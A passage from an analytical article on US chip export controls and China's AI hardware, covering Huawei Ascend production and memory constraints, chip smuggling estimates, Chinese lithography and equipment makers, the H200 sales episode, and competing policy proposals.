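Patel and colleagues also forecast that China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless it smuggled in more HBM. But Epoch AI estimates that production will nearly double to 1.5 million chips, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, or just under 4% of Nvidia's output. Patel and colleagues had ruled out slower types of memory as unsuitable for leading AI models, but Huawei found a way to use them.

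An AI model answers a request in two stages. In prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read much of its memory again. The Ascend 950PR, built for prefill, probably uses a slower memory similar to the kind in phones. It has 128 GB and can read 1.6 TB per second, so reading all of it takes 80 milliseconds. The 950DT, built for decode and training, has up to 144 GB of faster high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it can read in 36 milliseconds. Using different memory in the two chips lets Huawei save its HBM for decode and training.

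Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 older 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs in 2026. It expects 240,000 of the 950DTs to use Chinese HBM and the other 80,000 to use smuggled HBM. The 910Cs depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. The chips that use foreign memory provide roughly two fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026.

Epoch AI says that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That estimate excludes chips like the 950PR, which don't need HBM. If CXMT supplies the 950PR's memory, which Epoch AI thinks is possible, Huawei could produce about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 using only Chinese memory.

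CXMT is also expanding quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. By then, weak chips will hold Huawei back more than in 2026, because Nvidia's chips will have nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from almost three times. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at least 13 times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

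Chan's forecast and McGuire's argument can both be right, given these numbers. Chan predicts that Chinese AI will keep progressing, which requires more chips each year, while McGuire predicts that Huawei will not catch up with Nvidia. Chan's choice of foundry capacity as the bottleneck is doubtful. It does limit China, as Nikkei's sources also said, but the HBM shortage seems to limit Huawei more in 2026.

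Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will need even more memory. Huawei has moved the training version up by nine months, to early 2027. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian report, it will have 288 GB, twice as much as the largest 950DT, so the same supply of memory would fill only half as many chips.

### Foreign dies and smuggled chips

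Many of the Ascend chips in these totals contain dies from Taiwan. Officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies. Each Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so that is enough for 1 million chips. According to CSIS's industry sources, about 75% are successfully packaged, which leaves about 750,000.

Patel and colleagues put the number of TSMC dies higher, at 2.9 million. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, mostly the 910C. After packaging losses, TSMC's dies could have supplied nearly all of these chips. SMIC made some of the dies too, but Huawei's output in those years is weak evidence of how many dies SMIC can make on its own.

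Memory raises the same problem. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls. Including earlier purchases and other suppliers, Patel and colleagues put the total at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

Smuggled Nvidia chips make it harder to estimate a different quantity, the computing power that Chinese labs have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI infers the rest, so the upper part of the range is much less certain.

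Malaysia may be one route for smuggling chips into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of American prosecutions for chip smuggling. The suspicions about Megaspeed remain unproven.

### The largest Huawei data centre

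Satellite images help check how much of this hardware is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI used the images to track the construction of each building and look for signs that its cooling fans were turning, and combined this with company disclosures and data on chips. It believes the site uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips.

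Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In August 2024, the largest was a Google data centre with 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached that size two years later, when its third AI building began operating. With a fourth building, it may reach 104,000 by the end of 2026.

A site this big could train a serious model, but training also depends on software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, later claimed to have trained a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese AI chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question. Chan's forecast is more likely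 to hold for running models than for training the largest ones, because separate groups of chips can serve different users.

### Tau scaling

In May 2026 Huawei presented a plan to keep improving its chips without EUV machines. It calls the approach Tau scaling, after the Greek letter engineers use for a time delay. Huawei aims to reduce the time a whole system takes to move and process data, rather than focus on making transistors smaller, as chipmakers traditionally have. It plans to do this through faster connections, better software and LogicFolding, its name for stacking layers of circuits on top of each other.

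Huawei wants its stacked chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. It calculates density by dividing the number of transistors in all the layers by the area of one layer, and the transistors themselves stay at the 5–7 nm level. Epoch AI expects such a chip to use more power, cost more and have lower yields than a real 1.4 nm chip.

The first test of LogicFolding is the 2026 Kirin processor for Huawei's Mate 90 phones, which has two partly stacked layers. Huawei reports 54% more transistors for the same area, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed. If the processor achieves those figures in use, LogicFolding works on a small chip.

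AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. Epoch AI uses the example of a phone die of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. Both dies in a two-layer stack must work, so about half the stacks would be good. At the same defect rate, an AI die of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12%, and about 1% of the stacks would be good. A stacked AI chip also has to shed hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 watts in a phone.

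Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in several generations of phone chips before using it in an Ascend AI chip in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chips will reportedly stack circuits in 2028, using a 1.6 nm process.

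## Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. But any boost from them should be easiest to find among Chinese equipment makers, because a factory that can no longer buy an etching machine from Lam Research has to buy a Chinese one or do without.

### From volume use to prototype

China is much closer to replacing foreign machines in some steps of chipmaking than in others. A prototype shows that a machine can work, and a trial shows how it performs in a factory, but a machine adds to the supply of chips only once it is used in volume production.

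| Type of machine | Chinese makers | Furthest stage reached by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | NAURA, AMEC | Volume use |
| Etching, deposition and measurement | SiCarrier | Trials; volume use disputed |
| Dry DUV lithography, 90 nm class | SMEE | Volume production |
| Immersion DUV lithography, 28 nm class | Yuliangsheng, Aishengna, SMEE | Factory trials |
| EUV lithography | Huawei-led group in Shenzhen | Prototype that has not exposed a wafer |

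Paul Triolo, the analyst who appeared on Chan's podcast, argues in American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) that without the controls Chinese factories would have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior domestic machines, because they could buy from American and Japanese suppliers and play them off against each other. In 2022 the memory maker YMTC lost access to all American equipment and servicing and turned to the Chinese toolmakers NAURA and AMEC. Triolo thinks both companies moved from copying foreign designs to improving their own because their machines were being used in working factories.

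AMEC specialises in etching, while NAURA also makes deposition, cleaning and heating machines. AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers by the end of 2024, and NAURA reports about 3,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), NAURA's revenue was 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020.

SiCarrier's progress is harder to judge. The company showed about 30 machines at a trade fair in March 2025 and claims that most of China's advanced factories are using or testing its products. But Triolo quotes an executive at a large equipment maker who knew of no SiCarrier machines on the production lines of SMIC or Hua Hong. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, writes that Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, although the Financial Times has reported close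 technical and business ties.

### Lithography

SMEE's share of the lithography market is largest in i-line machines, which make older kinds of chips, but even there it is only 4% of world sales, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. Its best machine in regular production is a dry DUV model for 90 nm chips. Triolo writes that SMEE was supposed to finish a 28 nm immersion machine in late 2022, but the first one reached SMIC only in the summer of 2025. By 2026 SMEE said its 28 nm machine was in the last stage of customer testing.

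SMIC is also testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company linked to SiCarrier. The trial began by September 2025, and the Financial Times compared the design to a model ASML introduced in 2008. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, had started producing immersion machines. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* also repeats a plan, first published by The Information, to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

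Later reports disagree about the numbers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines, while Potkin's report two days earlier said deliveries were still to come. In September the Financial Times reported a target of 12 Yuliangsheng machines by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). ASML installs about 130 immersion machines in a typical year, so 12 would be about 9% of that.

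SMIC and Huawei are running their trials on chips simpler than AI processors, and Chinese foundries still rely on ASML. Nobody has published how fast the Chinese machines work or how accurately they align layers. ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nm. Alignment is especially important for SMIC because it relies on multi-patterning.

The machines also contain foreign parts. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss, a German company that says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. TrendForce reports that Yuliangsheng may have found them second-hand. Other critical parts come from Japan. Chinese foundries would gain a second source of machines, but new controls could still cut off the parts.

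In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to make immersion machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The production news a month later is consistent with that forecast, because a handful of machines on trial is far from commercial scale.

China's EUV effort is further behind. The Shenzhen prototype generates EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had not exposed a wafer. Beijing wants it to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources consider 2030 more realistic. A separate team in Harbin has built a light source of about 100 watts. ASML's production machines use about 600 watts, so each exposure with the Harbin source would take roughly six times as long.

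Triolo says China would also need very precise mirrors, nearly flawless masks to carry the circuit pattern, and machines to write those masks. He repeats an unverified account from industry observers that SiCarrier already has a prototype and could help Huawei make small numbers of chips with it by 2027. An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* is much less optimistic. Foundries began making chips in volume with ASML's EUV machines only in 2019, 15 years after 2004, though China may need less time because it can hire former ASML engineers and already knows which design works.

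### What China would have done anyway

China was trying to build up its chip equipment makers before the controls. The national chip fund of 2014 was meant to invest in equipment and materials as well as factories, and the equipment maker NAURA was receiving state support in 2021, a year before the Biden administration's controls. Perhaps Chinese equipment makers would have improved at much the same pace without the controls, helped by patient state investors and the world's largest market for their products.

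NAURA's support in 2021 is weak evidence for this, because Huawei had already lost access to TSMC by then. The 2014 fund is better evidence, but it shows what the government wanted rather than what factories bought. Triolo's main reply to people who say China always pursued self-reliance is that Chinese chipmakers had to compete with foreign ones and therefore wanted the best equipment, whatever Beijing's plans.

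The purchase figures support him. Chinese equipment made up about 10% of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2022, eight years after the national plan, and 35% in 2025. Late in 2025 officials began pressing companies to use at least 50% Chinese equipment in new production lines, but this came too late to explain most of the rise. Stockpiling may explain some of it. Chinese factories spent a record $49.5 billion on equipment in 2024, and a factory that has stockpiled foreign machines buys fewer of them the next year, which raises the Chinese share.

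China's share also varies by type of machine. It was over 40% in etching and deposition, where American suppliers had lost many customers, but only 18% in lithography, where ASML could still sell many DUV machines. SMIC has enough ASML machines for its 7 nm lines, so it does not need Chinese ones for the most demanding layers. These differences are consistent with factories buying Chinese equipment mainly when they have to. But lithography is also harder to copy, which could also explain its low share, and the Chinese share of measuring equipment was only 25% even though the leading supplier, KLA, is American.

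The controls therefore probably sped up NAURA and AMEC. The case is weaker for immersion lithography, where nobody yet knows whether the Chinese machines are good enough for volume production.

### The years lost

Even if the controls sped up China's toolmakers, they slowed its chip industry as a whole if the foundries lost more than the toolmakers gained. If the Dutch government had let ASML ship its EUV machine to China, Chinese engineers could have started learning to use it around 2020. If China's own EUV machines start producing chips in 2030, those engineers will have waited about ten years. The industry as a whole will have lost less time than that, because SMIC reached 7 nm without EUV.

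Suppose the controls have left China's chip industry L years behind where it would have been, but it now advances g times as fast as it would have done. The time it needs to make up the loss is

T = L / (g − 1)

If the industry has lost five years and now moves 25% faster than it otherwise would have, it will take 20 years to catch up with where it would have been without the controls. If it moves 50% faster, it will take ten. The controls could therefore have sped up China's chip industry and still leave it worse off into the 2040s. Nobody has measured the time lost or the speedup, and Chan does not say whether he expects the industry to make up the lost ground or only to move faster.

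Triolo goes further than Chan and says the American strategy has already failed. His own evidence does not support so strong a claim. He describes low yields for Huawei's AI chips and says the day when Chinese companies are fully free of US technology is "still quite distant". In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, NAURA and the design-software company Empyrean called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak", according to Tom's Hardware. They were calling for mergers, which gave them a reason to stress the industry's weaknesses.

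### Chinese labs as customers

The controls may also help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers. Chan (2026) told the House committee that Chinese AI labs have had to work with Huawei and Cambricon to make their software and hardware compatible. He thinks this could create a closed loop that excludes American technology. A lab that moves its model to Ascend chips finds faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and the next lab has an easier time. Huawei also learns what its customers need from the next chip.

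The loop is hard to start because most labs write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A lab that can buy enough Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite that software. Chan notes that the Ascend 950PR is more compatible with CUDA than earlier Huawei chips, so switching to it takes less work. That compatibility could also make it easier to switch back to Nvidia.

DeepSeek's experience shows the promise and limits of the loop. It failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the attempt let Huawei's engineers see what went wrong, and DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for other work. Starting with running a finished model is easier than starting with training, because a fault is less likely to ruin weeks of work.

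Other labs say they have gone further. In January 2026 Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and China Telecom said they had trained advanced models using only Huawei's chips and software. Triolo points out in American Affairs that both have state backing and want more of it, so they had a reason to publicise this. He also writes that reports of a 40 billion yuan order for Ascend chips from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were false. He expected the big internet companies to buy Nvidia's H200 if they could and to keep Chinese chips as a backup.

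### The H200 episode

Washington partly tested the opposite policy when it reopened sales of the H200. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow them, but Beijing objected, and Nvidia had sold none by mid-May 2026. In July, more Chinese companies had American licences, but deliveries remained negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

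Beijing relented somewhat in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia then stopped shipping. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October. She said Nvidia had no current plans to ship more, but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several large internet companies had received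 about 10,000 each.

At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s. Either Nvidia had not counted most of the stored chips as sales in that quarter, or the figure of 600,000 is too high. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so 600,000 of them would provide about two thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's 2026 output. If the 600,000 figure is right, Beijing kept out a large amount of computing power that its own companies wanted.

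ITIF argues that American chips would take orders away from Huawei. But although Chinese companies may prefer Nvidia, they can't buy its chips if their government blocks the imports.

The episode does not show what would have happened if Washington had kept selling advanced chips. By the time of the offer, Beijing had faced more than six years of US controls. It may have refused the H200 because it had learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers, or it may have wanted to replace them from the start and used the controls as an opportunity. The refusal fits either explanation. The offer also covered an older generation of chips and no manufacturing equipment, so the episode is little evidence about NAURA or AMEC.

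### Sell, tighten or invest

In a 2025 Brookings commentary, John Villasenor warns that overly aggressive bans on AI chips can backfire. Like ITIF, he would sell China capable American chips to weaken its incentive to replace them. Triolo applies the same reasoning to equipment and thinks relaxing the controls is the only way Washington can hold back China's toolmakers. *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, published in American Affairs, reports that American toolmakers were making a similar complaint by the summer of 2024, though they also had sales to win back. The H200 episode makes it doubtful that Beijing would let its factories return to American machines, especially now that it is pressing them to buy Chinese ones.

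McGuire, who made the comparison between Huawei and Nvidia, wants tighter controls on equipment. In *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he calls these controls the most decisive advantage the US has, because China finds advanced equipment hard to replace. He says they have slowed China but have too many gaps. Dutch and Japanese companies, unlike American ones, can supply and service machines in advanced Chinese factories. He would restrict sales of equipment for advanced chips to all of China and extend US rules to allied suppliers until their governments adopt matching ones.

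In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP also found that gaps in the rules on servicing let Chinese factories maintain restricted machines. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced that month, would ban sales and servicing of immersion DUV machines for five leading Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. Chinese factories have been preparing by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market. A servicing ban could quickly reduce China's chip output, since SMIC makes its advanced chips on ASML machines. It would also give SMIC a much stronger reason to make the Aishengna machines work.

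McGuire's plan covers Chinese toolmakers as well as foundries, which partly answers that objection. Yuliangsheng would find it harder to replace ASML without foreign lenses and light sources. But Huawei is already investing in Chinese suppliers of both, and tighter rules on parts could bring those suppliers more orders.

Wessner would combine targeted controls with sustained investment in American innovation. Chan's position is closest to Wessner's, because he also wants selective controls and more effort at home, and he has not recommended selling China better chips to weaken Huawei.

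Rhodium Group estimates what the present choice could mean for computing power. In its first scenario, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the other, it enforces the controls strictly, stops smuggling and unregulated rentals, and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium compares the computing power installed in the US with the total available to Chinese companies in 2030:

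| US policy | US lead if China's chip expansion is weak | US lead if China's chip expansion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures allow a rough test of the argument that controls backfire. If strict enforcement guaranteed that China's chip expansion would succeed, and deals guaranteed that it would be weak, the US would have five times as much computing power as China under either policy. If the controls help China's chip industry any less than that, strict enforcement leaves the US further ahead in 2030. The estimates do not cover later years, when a stronger Chinese chip industry would matter more.

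In November 2026 Washington moved towards strict enforcement. Besides restricting rentals, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List. Rhodium still thinks an inconsistent policy between the two scenarios is most likely, because the White House worries about Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Rhodium expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance.
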